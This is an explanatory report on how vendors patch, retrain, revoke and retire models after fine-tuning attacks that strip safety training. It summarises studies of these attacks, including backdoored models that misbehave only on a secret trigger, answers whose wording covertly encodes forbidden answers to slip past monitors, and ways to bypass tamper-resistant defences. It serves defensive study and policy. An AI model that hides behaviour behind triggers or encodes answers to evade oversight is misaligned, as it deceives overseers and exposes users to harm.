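# Patching, retraining and retiring models after a fine-tuning attack is discovered

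## Fine-tuning attacks and what is left to deal with afterwards

A fine-tuning attack uses a small amount of extra training to remove a language model's safeguards. Before release, the developer usually trains the model further to decline requests for things like malware or hate speech, which researchers call safety alignment. Many developers then let customers train the model again on their own examples, for instance to teach it a house style or a specialist task. That extra training can also undo the refusals, cheaply and sometimes by accident. When somebody discovers a new way of doing this, the developer has to work out which models, services and copies already exist, and which of them anyone can still change. The answer depends mostly on who holds the weights, the numbers that make up the model and are set by training.

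### Base models, snapshots, fine-tuned models and adapters

A base model is the model that a developer releases or offers for tuning, before any customer trains it further. Some of the technical literature uses the term only for models without any safety training, but the base models relevant to fine-tuning attacks have had that training, which is what the attacks remove.

Customers who build software on a model do not want its behaviour to change unexpectedly when the developer revises it. Platforms therefore offer snapshots, which are fixed, dated versions of the weights, such as OpenAI's `gpt-4.1-nano-2025-04-14`. However, any weakness in a snapshot also remains for as long as the platform serves the snapshot.

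A fine-tuned model is a base model that has had further training on a customer's or user's own examples. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets the minimum at only 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. The training may change all the model's weights, or it may leave them unchanged and put the result into an adapter, a small set of added weights. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) puts the usual size of an adapter at a few hundred megabytes and notes that users can swap adapters to suit the task. An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on.

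### Who does the training, and who keeps the result

Under a closed vendor, a company that does not publish its weights, the customer never touches the model. On OpenAI's platform the customer uploads a file of examples, picks a base model and starts a job. The training runs on OpenAI's machines for some minutes or hours, and the customer gets back a name to put into later requests. The weights stay with OpenAI. (OpenAI closed this service to newcomers in May 2026 and is winding it down, though existing fine-tuned models keep running for now.)

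A host is a company that runs, and often tunes, open-weight models made by others. For the customer, the process is much the same, with an upload, a job and a finished model. But according to Together AI's *Deploy a fine-tuned model*, a customer of that host can either run the finished model on the host's machines or download it, as an adapter or as "merged" weights, which combine the adapter and the base model in one file. A customer who has the merged file can keep running the model even if the host stops serving the base model.

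The remaining possibility is to fine-tune a model without using a service. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) defines open weights as weights that the developer publishes, so that anyone can run the model locally, inspect it and adapt it. A user who downloads them and trains on their own computer doesn't send the examples to anyone, and no one else checks the data, the settings or the result.

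### What an attack achieves

The usual starting point is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (October 2023), though the models it covers are now outdated. Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT, and Meta's open-weight Llama 2. They wrote 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5. Before tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo got the worst grade on 1.8% of the instructions. After tuning on 10 harmful examples through OpenAI's public service, which cost less than $0.20, it got the worst grade on 88.8%. With 100 examples, this rose only slightly, to 91.8%. The smallest Llama 2 chat model went from 0.3% to 50.0% with 10 examples and to 80.0% with 100.

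The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples. In their policy brief on the study, Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), the researchers infer that the tuning uncovered bad behaviour the guardrails had been holding back, more than it taught the model new bad behaviour. The tuned models also kept their ordinary abilities. However, the percentages are a limited measure of harm. Qi and colleagues concede that their assessment is "somewhat conceptual", and a grade of 5 records a clear breach of policy without distinguishing an answer that would help a criminal from one that is merely offensive.

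Two further results from the study matter more for what a vendor does after discovering an attack. In one experiment, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 examples with no overtly harmful content raised its share of worst-grade answers from 0% to 87.3%, and none of the moderation tools tried flagged any of the examples. In another, training on ordinary public datasets that an honest customer might use raised the share from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. A vendor therefore cannot tell whether a tuned model has lost its safeguards from how the data looks or what the customer intended. A vendor that searches for damaged models will find some that belong to attackers and, in all likelihood, more that belong to people who don't know anything is wrong.

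Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) again found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that purely harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model.

### What exists on the day of discovery

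When a researcher finds a new fine-tuning attack, there are four things someone might want to change: the tuning service that allowed it, the base model whose safeguards were easy to remove, the fine-tuned models customers made before the attack was known, and copies of any of these models on other people's machines. Control over them depends on how the model reaches its users.

| | Closed vendor | Host of open models | Self-hosted open model |
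|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tuning service | Vendor | Host | No service exists; the user runs the training |
| Base model | Vendor | Host, for the copy it serves | User, for their own copy |
| Fine-tuned models made before the fix | Vendor; the customer has only a name | Host, for those on its machines; customer, for those already downloaded | User |
| Copies on other people's machines | None, barring theft or a leak | Whoever downloaded them | Whoever holds them |

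The developer of an open-weight model does not appear in the two right-hand columns. It can publish a better version and stop distributing the old one, but it has no control over copies others have already downloaded.

The table shows that the distinction between closed and open models matters much more after a fine-tuning attack than during it. Stanford HAI argues that policymakers should pay less attention to this distinction, because tuning services bring the risks of closed models much closer to those of open ones. This seems right about the attack itself, since 10 examples were enough to seriously damage either kind of model. But a closed vendor that learns of an attack still has all its weights, including every fine-tuned model the attacker has made, and can switch any of them off, which no one can do with open weights.

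### Four responses and what each can reach

A vendor or host has four basic responses:

- Patch the tuning service, by changing its checks on the data, the settings or the result. This reaches the service only.
- Retrain the base model and release a new snapshot. This replaces the base model for future customers, while the old snapshot stays in use until the platform withdraws it.
- Revoke, which means disabling a particular customer's fine-tuned model or access. This reaches earlier fine-tuned models, provided that the vendor or host still has them.
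- Shut down the old snapshot. This reaches the base model and, where the platform ties the two together as OpenAI does, every fine-tuned model built on it.

None of the four reaches a copy on somebody else's machine.

Patching is normally the quickest of these responses, but even a good patch may be only partly effective. Qi and colleagues tested one possible patch on GPT-3.5 Turbo by mixing examples of proper refusals into the customer's training data. With 100 such examples and 100 harmful ones, the share of worst-grade answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, which was still more than twelve times the rate in the untouched model. The patch also helps only with jobs that start after it is introduced, so models that have already finished training are unchanged.

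Retraining is slower because a model is harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can usually fix a flaw by editing the faulty lines and sending out a corrected copy, but Zingg and colleagues argue that language models have no equally simple and robust fix. Lighter methods, such as another round of safety tuning, are not very robust, and a robust repair would probably mean training the model again at great expense. A new base model also doesn't fix the models already fine-tuned from the old one. Their weights or adapters derive from the old snapshot, so customers have to tune again to benefit from the new one.

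Revocation removes one model without affecting others, but somebody has to identify that model first. Shutdown doesn't require this step, so it also removes the models of every customer who did nothing wrong.

A vendor could in principle repair those customers' models instead of withdrawing them. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) presents a method that copies the part of the base model's weights associated with refusing into a fine-tuned model whose refusals have weakened, with no new training. This would suit customers who lost the safeguards by accident, but an attacker with a copy of the weights has no reason to accept the repair.

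### The stages of a response

A full response to an attack has five stages: discovery, a private report to the vendor, a fix, a search for earlier victims or abusers, and the retirement of whatever remains. In practice the stages overlap, and a vendor may never reach the last two. The period of exposure is the time between stages, when the attack, or a model it produced, still works.

A model is exposed before anyone discovers the attack. OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo to customers in August 2023, and Qi and colleagues published in October, so any customer could have exploited the weakness in the weeks between. As far as Qi and colleagues knew, their harmful examples did not trigger any of OpenAI's safety measures, so an earlier attacker might not have triggered any either.

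A private report is meant to give the vendor time to respond before an attack becomes public. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI of their results before publication, and warned readers that the company might have added protections since the experiments. They also withheld some of their most harmful test material. Private reporting works well when one company can act on it. For an open-weight model, the researcher can tell the developer and perhaps the larger hosts, but people who run their own copies will learn of the attack at the same time as everyone else, including attackers.

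The search for affected models comes after the fix and is probably the hardest stage. A closed vendor at least has records. The name of a fine-tuned model on OpenAI's platform contains the name of the snapshot behind it, so OpenAI can list the models that descend from a weak snapshot. The list has to be thorough because one bad model can have descendants, since customers can start a new job from a model they have already tuned. OpenAI also saves intermediate versions from the last three passes through the training data, and customers can use each of them as a model. Disabling only the final model would leave these versions available.

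Telling the damaged models from the sound ones is harder still. If the vendor has kept the uploaded data, it can scan the data again with a better filter, which the study suggests would catch the crude cases. When the researchers used GPT-4 as a judge, it flagged all 100 of the openly harmful examples that OpenAI's own checks had let through, but none of the 10 subtler ones. Testing the models directly can also fail, because an attacker can train a model to misbehave only when a request contains a secret trigger. Qi and colleagues built such a model, known as a backdoored model, to see whether a safety test would detect it. The model gave worst-grade answers to 4.2% of the ordinary test instructions, not far above the original model's 1.8%, and to 63.3% of the same instructions when they included the trigger. A vendor that ran only the ordinary test would likely have passed it.

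Retirement eventually removes what the search missed, at least on a closed platform, but it seldom happens quickly. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most models, with an exception for safety concerns, and lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. That is three years after the study, and OpenAI's stated reasons are reliability and a simpler choice of models, not the attack.

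The four objects therefore stay exposed for different lengths of time. The tuning service is exposed until the patch, and an old snapshot until its shutdown. A fine-tuned model is exposed until it is revoked or its base model is shut down, whichever comes first. The developer of a self-hosted open model can publish a fixed version, but it has no list of users to search and cannot retire copies on other people's machines.

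## Changing the tuning service without changing the model

A vendor can patch its tuning service without changing the base model's weights. It can screen the data customers upload, limit the training settings they choose, test the finished model before releasing it, and filter requests and answers while the model is in use. Only this filtering automatically covers models that were fine-tuned before the patch, because the other checks run during the tuning job.

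### The four places for a patch

According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the company checks each uploaded file for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training, and stops the job if it finds content above a set severity. OpenAI rejects files with too many examples that break its usage policies. Its screening seems to have improved since 2023, when Qi and colleagues got 100 openly harmful examples past it. When Kazdan, Yu and colleagues tried to tune GPT-4o on harmful data for *No, of course I can!* (2025), the service blocked the job. However, their own attack uses only data that looks harmless, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only slightly more of its training examples (10.2%) than of the ordinary public dataset the researchers had started from (9.8%).

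Limits on training settings apply when a job starts. Customers can usually choose the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the batch size, the number of examples used in each step.

OpenAI and Microsoft test tuned models between training and first use. OpenAI assesses every tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions and advice on illicit acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many answers fail. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and scores the answers in the same four areas it uses to check the training data. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

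The more serious of the two weaknesses in tests of this kind is that a standard set of questions can miss what an attacker has trained, as Qi and colleagues found with their backdoored model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had a language model judge whether tuning jobs were attacks. When it could only test the models on Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful instructions, it caught 19.4% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 0.6% with no false alarms allowed.

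The other weakness is that test results are noisy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models. Safety scores differed, often substantially, between models tuned on the same data with the same settings but a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. A job that produces a model near the pass mark could therefore fail, then pass when rerun with a different seed. Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails its checks, which is fair to honest customers but also lets an attacker try again without paying for the failed attempts. Both companies describe running the test once, at the end of the job.

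Filtering in use, by contrast, applies to every request, whichever model the request goes to and whenever the customer tuned it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes such a system for GPT-5 and later models. OpenAI sorts requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly makes high-risk requests, OpenAI sends it an error and a warning email, then cuts off its access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. It can also block a single end user. However, OpenAI says it currently applies these restrictions to suspicious biological or chemical activity, and the models it lists for supervised fine-tuning are versions of GPT-4.1, which the description doesn't cover. The same page says safety checks run on all fine-tuned models, but for details it refers to the test before release.

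Kazdan and colleagues tried two filters of this type on three open-weight models. One was a separate safety model that censored harmful answers. The other had the original, untuned model write the first 15 tokens (word fragments) of each answer before the tuned model took over. Both worked well against a version of Qi and colleagues' attack, which uses harmless-looking examples to give the model a new persona. That attack succeeded 49% to 73% of the time without a filter, 9% to 11% with the safety model and 14% to 21% when the original model wrote the opening. The filters were less effective against Kazdan and colleagues' own attack, which takes effect later in the answer. It succeeded 35% to 66% of the time without a filter, 31% to 47% with the safety model and 29% to 60% when the original model wrote the opening. A filter can therefore be applied to models that have already been tuned,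 but it can miss attacks it wasn't built to stop.

### A confirmed fix at Google

Researchers have published dates for two disclosures to large vendors, and the dates measure different things.

*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in Google's tuning service, which the researchers reported to the company. The service gave customers figures on the progress of training, and the researchers used these to strengthen prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something a model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page, which makes the model obey an outsider. This is not strictly a fine-tuning attack, because no model loses its safeguards. On 40 test cases, the strengthened injections succeeded 82% of the time against Gemini 1.0 Pro and 65% against Gemini 1.5 Flash, up from 42.5% and 27.5% without the strengthening. Tuning was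 free, and all the attacks together cost less than $10.

The researchers told Google on 18 November 2024. About 19 weeks later, in early April 2025, Google "constrained the API parameters that they were relying on" by setting a minimum learning rate and a minimum batch size of 4, so that an attacker could no longer match the reported figures to individual inputs.

This counts as a confirmed fix, since Google described the change and Labunets and colleagues list the new limits among the settings in force in April 2025. It is confirmed only for the Gemini API, the interface the researchers had attacked. Google also offers tuning through Vertex AI, its platform for businesses, but authorisation errors prevented the researchers from rechecking the limits there. The fix also doesn't affect injections an attacker had already built. Those built against one release of Gemini 1.0 Pro succeeded 88%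 of the time against another release, so they could remain useful for as long as Google serves similar models. Disabling the attacker's fine-tuned models wouldn't help either, because the injections work without them once built.

Labunets and colleagues doubt that limiting the tuning settings will work as a general defence. Honest developers need different learning rates for datasets of different sizes, and low rates often make training more stable, so every limit makes the service less useful to paying customers. They also think that screening the data would fail, because an attacker can disguise it. Google evidently decided that its limit on low learning rates was worth the inconvenience to customers, which seems reasonable when few honest customers would want rates as low as those it ruled out.

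Vendors may also patch without announcing it. Around January 2025, while the researchers were running their attack on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, OpenAI began to enforce a higher minimum learning rate. The researchers had not yet prepared a report for the company and know of no explanation for the change.

### An acknowledgement at OpenAI

Kazdan and colleagues describe a fine-tuning attack they call "No, of Course I Can Execute". Tuning on 1,000 examples, for about $85, raised GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers from 8.6% to 57%. The rate for Claude 3 Haiku, which they tuned through Amazon's cloud, rose from 1.3% to 72%.

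The researchers first told OpenAI on 17 January 2025 and filed a formal bug report on 23 January. OpenAI acknowledged the vulnerability and paid a bounty on 21 February, 35 days after first contact. OpenAI and Anthropic each endorsed a short statement that the company understood the vulnerability and had given permission to publish. Neither statement mentions a change to a tuning service.

OpenAI took 35 days to accept that the weakness was real, but that figure doesn't measure how long customers could go on exploiting it. Comparing it with Google's 134 days therefore doesn't show that OpenAI was faster. Because OpenAI agreed to publication, the method became public with no fix on record.

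The best evidence on what happened later comes from an October 2025 study by Egler and colleagues. They ran eight known attacks, including this one, through OpenAI's service, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as base models. They confirmed that every attack succeeded and report that all the tuned models got past existing defences. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the work almost certainly took place after the bounty, and the attack still worked on at least one of the three models. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness since then, and its unexplained change of January 2025 suggests that it might not announce a fix.

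### Why checks on single examples cannot be enough

Most of the checks so far are pointwise, meaning they judge each training example or answer on its own. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that such checks cannot stop every attack, however accurate they become.

The argument has two premises. First, vendors allow some requests that contain harmful text if the request itself is harmless. For example, a forum moderator may need to ask whether a threatening post breaks the rules, and a translator may need to translate it. Second, a model can word its answers to ordinary questions in several ways without raising suspicion. If an attacker can tune the model so that its choice of wording depends on the answer to a forbidden question, anyone who knows the arrangement can read that answer from the wording. Yet each exchange,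 taken alone, is one that the untuned model might have had with an honest user, so a filter strict enough to block it would also block the honest user.

Davies and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's service with multiple-choice questions about explosives and copyright theft. Two versions of the attack each got 98.4% of the explosives questions right. The researchers then added their own two monitors, one for breaches of OpenAI's rules and one for suspicious exchanges, and counted every flagged answer as a failure. The two versions still scored 96.7% and 82.0%, while two older attacks that rely on coded text fell to 16.4% and 34.4%.

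The premise that vendors must allow harmful text in harmless requests is the most open to challenge, because a vendor could change this policy. Banning such text only from training files is not enough. When the researchers trained on harmless questions only, one version still got 96.7% of the explosives questions right, with no answers flagged. The vendor would also have to ban harmful text from requests made when the model is in use, which would stop moderators and translators from doing their work. But the practical danger is smaller than these scores imply. The experiments cover only multiple-choice questions, the attackers had many similar questions with known answers to train on, and Davies and colleagues don't consider this the most practical way to misuse a tuning service.

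The conclusion also does not rule out checks that look at many examples together, or at an account over time. The researchers made such checks harder by training GPT-4o mini to use up to nine wordings for each answer, with little loss of accuracy, so that a small sample would look more ordinary. They built no such detector to test this against, so the result is only suggestive. Looking at an account over time is also not enough by itself. OpenAI's system for GPT-5 counts high-risk requests from an organisation over days, but it classifies the requests one at a time, so an attack that never produces a high-risk request would not add to the count.

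Egler and colleagues come closer to checking the whole job. Their auditor, a language model with no special training for the task, can read the training file, question both the original and the tuned model, run code, and adapt a benchmark to test for a suspected attack. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. With all its tools and a threshold of 9, it caught the attack in 90 of 160 audits (56.2%), with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It caught each of the eight attacks at least once, including two that hide harmful data in a code. Reading the training file was the most useful single tool, but with that tool alone the auditor caught only 23.1%.

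These results are promising, but they wouldn't yet support automatic blocking. The 1% false-alarm rate comes from one false alarm in 100 audits, 20 on each of five harmless jobs. If that rate held up and one job in 1,000 were an attack, the auditor would still flag about 18 honest customers for every attacker it caught. The eight attacks also did not include those of Davies and colleagues, so it isn't clear whether an auditor that reads everything would notice a pattern spread across ordinary answers. The auditor needs only the training file and the two models, so a vendor that had kept these could also audit old jobs, which it cannot do by changing the settings for new ones.

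### What tightening does to honest developers

Complaints on OpenAI's developer forum give some idea of what stricter checks are like for customers. They are unverified individual reports, and people whose jobs pass have little reason to post, so the complaints don't show how common the problems are.

In an undated thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer tuning GPT-4.1 mini wrote that a model failed OpenAI's safety test although an earlier one, tuned with the same dataset, seed and settings, had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again, and suggested waiting a day or two before retrying a rejected job. This points to a change on OpenAI's side, but the reply doesn't include details of it.

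*Fine-tuning blocked*, a forum thread from October 2025, reports that OpenAI accepted a dataset for GPT-3.5 but refused it as unsafe for the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models. According to the thread, OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged none of the entries, even at a very strict threshold. Another user in the thread complains that a dataset was blocked a month after they prepared it. OpenAI's forum index *fine tuning problems* also lists an August 2025 thread whose title describes a file that passed the public tool and was still rejected. Developers evidently cannot rely on the public tool to predict whether the service will accept a dataset. If the account of GPT-3.5 is accurate, the service was also stricter with newer base models, which would have left the old one an easier target for attackers.

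In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a customer protests that OpenAI flagged a $500 job for harassment even though the data taught a formal computer language and contained no negative words. OpenAI's support later told the customer that there had been no charge because the job had failed. In *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, another developer describes a job that finished training in about 47 minutes but then failed because of an internal error in the safety test. The developer got no model, even though the test had not produced a result.

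Some of these alarms may have been correct. The posters judge by their datasets, but the test before release is run on the tuned model, and Qi and colleagues found that ordinary data can weaken a model's safeguards. In their audits, Egler and colleagues found that a model they had tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests, though its answers were not particularly helpful or coherent. A vendor that blocks a model like this is right that the model is unsafe, but would be wrong to suspect the customer of an attack. It would help if the vendor said whether it had found fault with the model or the customer. OpenAI names the categories in which a tuned model failed, but the developer whose file it refused as unsafe had to guess what was wrong with the file.

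### What a patch is good for

The clearest evidence that vendors can block known attacks is a comparison that Kazdan and colleagues ran on GPT-4o. OpenAI blocked the openly harmful data. The persona attack, which had been very effective against GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, produced harmful answers 1.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the model without fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that OpenAI moderates fine-tuned models more strictly. Their own attack, which was new to OpenAI, produced harmful answers 57% of the time on the same service.

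Egler and colleagues also included the older persona attack among the eight attacks they confirmed, so it still worked on at least one base model that OpenAI offered for tuning. A patch may cover only the newest models, or only one version of an attack.

A patch is still worth making quickly, because most people who misuse a tuning service will probably copy a published method rather than invent one. OpenAI is now winding its service down, but Microsoft (2026) was still adding features to its own in April 2026, so vendors will keep needing patches. Each patch protects jobs that start after the change against a known method.

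## Retraining the base model

A patch to the tuning service does not touch the base model, so anyone who gets past the new checks will find the safeguards as easy to remove as before. The more thorough response is to change the weights and release a new snapshot. People use the word "retraining" for three ways of doing this, which differ greatly in cost and effect. A developer can give the existing weights more safety training. It can train them specifically to keep their safeguards under later fine-tuning, which researchers call tamper-resistant training. Or it can start again and pretrain a new model on filtered data. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of general text.)

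Anyone with a model's weights can try extra safety training or tamper-resistant training on their own copy, and university researchers have done both with Meta's open-weight Llama models. But only the company that controls the base model can give the retrained model to all its customers, and only a company with a full training pipeline can pretrain again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that safety training and data filtering both need a lot of computing power, large datasets and access to the training pipeline.

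### More safety training on the same weights

The developer collects harmful requests, including some the new attack made the model answer, and pairs each with a refusal. It then trains the model to produce the refusals, or to prefer them to harmful answers, and tests the result before releasing it as a new snapshot. This is the cheapest kind of retraining because it starts from a finished model, though the developer still has to pay for the examples and a full round of tests.

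The weakness of safety training, which the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 Turbo pointed to, is that it holds back what a model can do without removing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the view that such training is often only a "wrapper". *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods that developers apply after pretraining have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps (weight updates) of hostile fine-tuning.

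In 2025, FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, found no sign that newer models were harder to attack, as they should be if successive rounds of safety training were solving the problem. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers fine-tune, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. Their attack trained a model to comply whenever a harmful request came in a particular form. The strongest version brought nearly every model close to the top of a scale of how willing, specific and convincing its answers were. A fine-tuning job on a closed model cost $50 on average, and removing GPT-4.1's refusals took less than an hour.

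In several cases the newer model was more vulnerable. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, was generally much more susceptible than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both ran on a Google service that did not moderate training data, so screening cannot explain the difference. However, the scale does not measure whether the answers are correct, and these models are now well behind the best available.

Results from 2026 qualify this finding but don't overturn it. Li and colleagues ran a range of attacks on open models under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with its size. Attacks that edit the weights directly did work less well on modern open models than on earlier ones. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested attacks that used prompts rather than fine-tuning. Robustness improved markedly from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude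 Fable 5, but most of the gain disappeared in the next release, Fable 5.1.

Murphy and colleagues found that the prompts that worked best on an untuned model also tended to make the strongest fine-tuning attacks. This evidence is indirect, and they had few data points. Neither 2026 study repeated their attack on newer closed models, so it is unclear whether today's closed models would resist it better. Vendors cannot assume that a newer snapshot is safer, and should test each one separately for each type of harm.

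### Tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training tries to make the safeguards themselves hard to remove. A prominent method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters (weights). In the version that restricts dangerous knowledge, the method works as follows:

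1. Install an ordinary safeguard. The researchers scrambled the model's internal representation of text on the dangerous subject and kept its performance on other text as steady as they could.
2. Simulate an attack by fine-tuning the protected model on dangerous material for up to 64 steps.
3. Measure how much the simulated attack achieved, and adjust the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less.
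4. In the same adjustment, penalise any loss of ordinary ability.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 750 times in all, with different simulated attacks.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · average of L₁(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L₂(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, L₁ is high if the attacked model has become confident about the dangerous material, and L₂ is high if the model has lost ordinary abilities. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set them to 4 and 1.

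TAR's training ran on eight high-end graphics processors, which a university can afford. Training larger models this way would cost much more, because each weight update requires another simulated attack. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because they considered it expensive and delicate.

#### What TAR achieved

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR with multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge, where random guessing scores 25%. In biology, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. They attacked the protected models in 26 ways, usually with 500 steps of fine-tuning. The TAR model averaged 35.2% after the attacks, while models with four other safeguards averaged 61% to 66%.

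The average includes some failures, as four of the 26 attacks brought the TAR model back to 60% or more. TAR also lowered the model's score on general knowledge outside biology from 67.3% to 54.7%. Another version, which Tamirisa and colleagues trained to protect refusals, did less well. After fine-tuning, prompts designed to get around refusals succeeded against it 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

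A developer that has just learned of an attack can train against it, as researchers did with TAR. An early version of TAR failed against one kind of attack, and the attacked model scored 58.7% on the biology questions. When the researchers added short simulations of that attack to the training, the score fell to 29.7%.

#### What happened when others tested it

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Tamirisa and colleagues claimed at the time that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi's team ran three of the original 1,000-step attacks five times each, using the original code and different random seeds. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the biology score to about 45%. In the reruns, the best attempt with each attack exceeded 60%, close to the unprotected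 model's score. The best attempt matters more than the average because an attacker can try as often as they like and keep the best result.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a software fault that had overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks had presented the data only in orders already used in TAR's training. Their published paper reports consistent protection for 500 steps and variable protection at 1,000, so the two teams now largely agree about TAR's performance at 1,000 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues also found that small changes to the attacks' training settings made them succeed more reliably. The one other defence they tested, RepNoise, also failed when they simply repeated the attack.

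They then ran the TAR model through a wider set of tests than the original study used. The results below are for the updated model that Tamirisa and colleagues released after fixing a problem in their training data.

| Test | Original Llama 3 model | Same model with TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, correct answers | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming, correct answers | 54.7% | 21.1% |
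| Harmful requests answered, first benchmark | 4.3% | 18.8% |
| Harmful requests answered, second benchmark | 22.2% | 32.2% |

The model also often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions about biology, such as what microbiology is. Few customers would accept a new snapshot with losses like these. Training that protected against one danger also made the model more compliant with harmful requests in general, which is awkward for a developer. Qi, Wei and colleagues suspect that the new training partly overwrote the earlier safety training.

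#### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav questioned an assumption behind these defences, that an attacker has to teach the model harmful behaviour. A pretrained model already contains a great deal of potentially harmful knowledge, so an attacker may only need to stop it from refusing. The three researchers tried two simple methods that involve no further training. One interferes with the internal signal that leads a model to refuse, and the other alters the start of its answer.

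Kuo and colleagues tested these methods on models protected with TAR or with SEAM, a defence that makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. In their summary, the attack success rate rose from below 10% to 16–96%. The high figures come mainly from SEAM. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, interfering with the refusal signal raised the success rate against SEAM from 0–2% to 73–96%, depending on the benchmark. Against TAR, the same method raised it from 5% to 26% on one benchmark and from 4% to 62% on another. On the remaining benchmark, the TAR model gave harmful answers 29% of the time without any attack, so the starting rate was not below 10% in every case. The paper's TAR results are also inconsistent, with 33% in one table and 77% in another for an attack on that benchmark.

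The study has two other limitations. It counted an attack as successful if any of 96 variants worked, although 10 variants chosen in advance achieved about 85% of the full rate on average. Kuo and colleagues also trained TAR themselves, using simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps. They used it to protect refusals, for which Tamirisa and colleagues had reported only a modest benefit. The study is therefore strong evidence against SEAM but weaker evidence against TAR, and it doesn't test TAR's main use, restricting dangerous knowledge. When Kuo and colleagues added the refusal attack to the training, attack success rates fell by only 10% to 20%.

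Casper and colleagues report that the best resistance independent testers have confirmed is around several hundred fine-tuning steps, and that longer-lasting methods tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency. They add that even several thousand steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Tamper-resistant training may therefore stop people who copy a single published recipe, but it isn't a good reason to think open weights are safe to release.

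### Pretraining again on filtered data

Filtering the pretraining data is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model list key terms from about 24,000 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They then searched the whole pretraining dataset and kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total. They either discarded the rest or passed them to a small classifier, which kept the ones that looked harmless. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what was left.

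The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors and used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training. It therefore adds little work for a developer that is going to pretrain a model anyway, but a developer responding to an attack on an existing model has to train a whole new one. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter was ineffective.

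The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models were small, however, and the researchers did not try to make them competitive with the best models of their size.

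*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research, on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced knowledge of the filtered subject more in larger models. That is encouraging because larger models might be expected to learn more from whatever the filter missed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also had a model unlearn a subject at intervals during pretraining, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much training text to restore the knowledge as with filtering alone.

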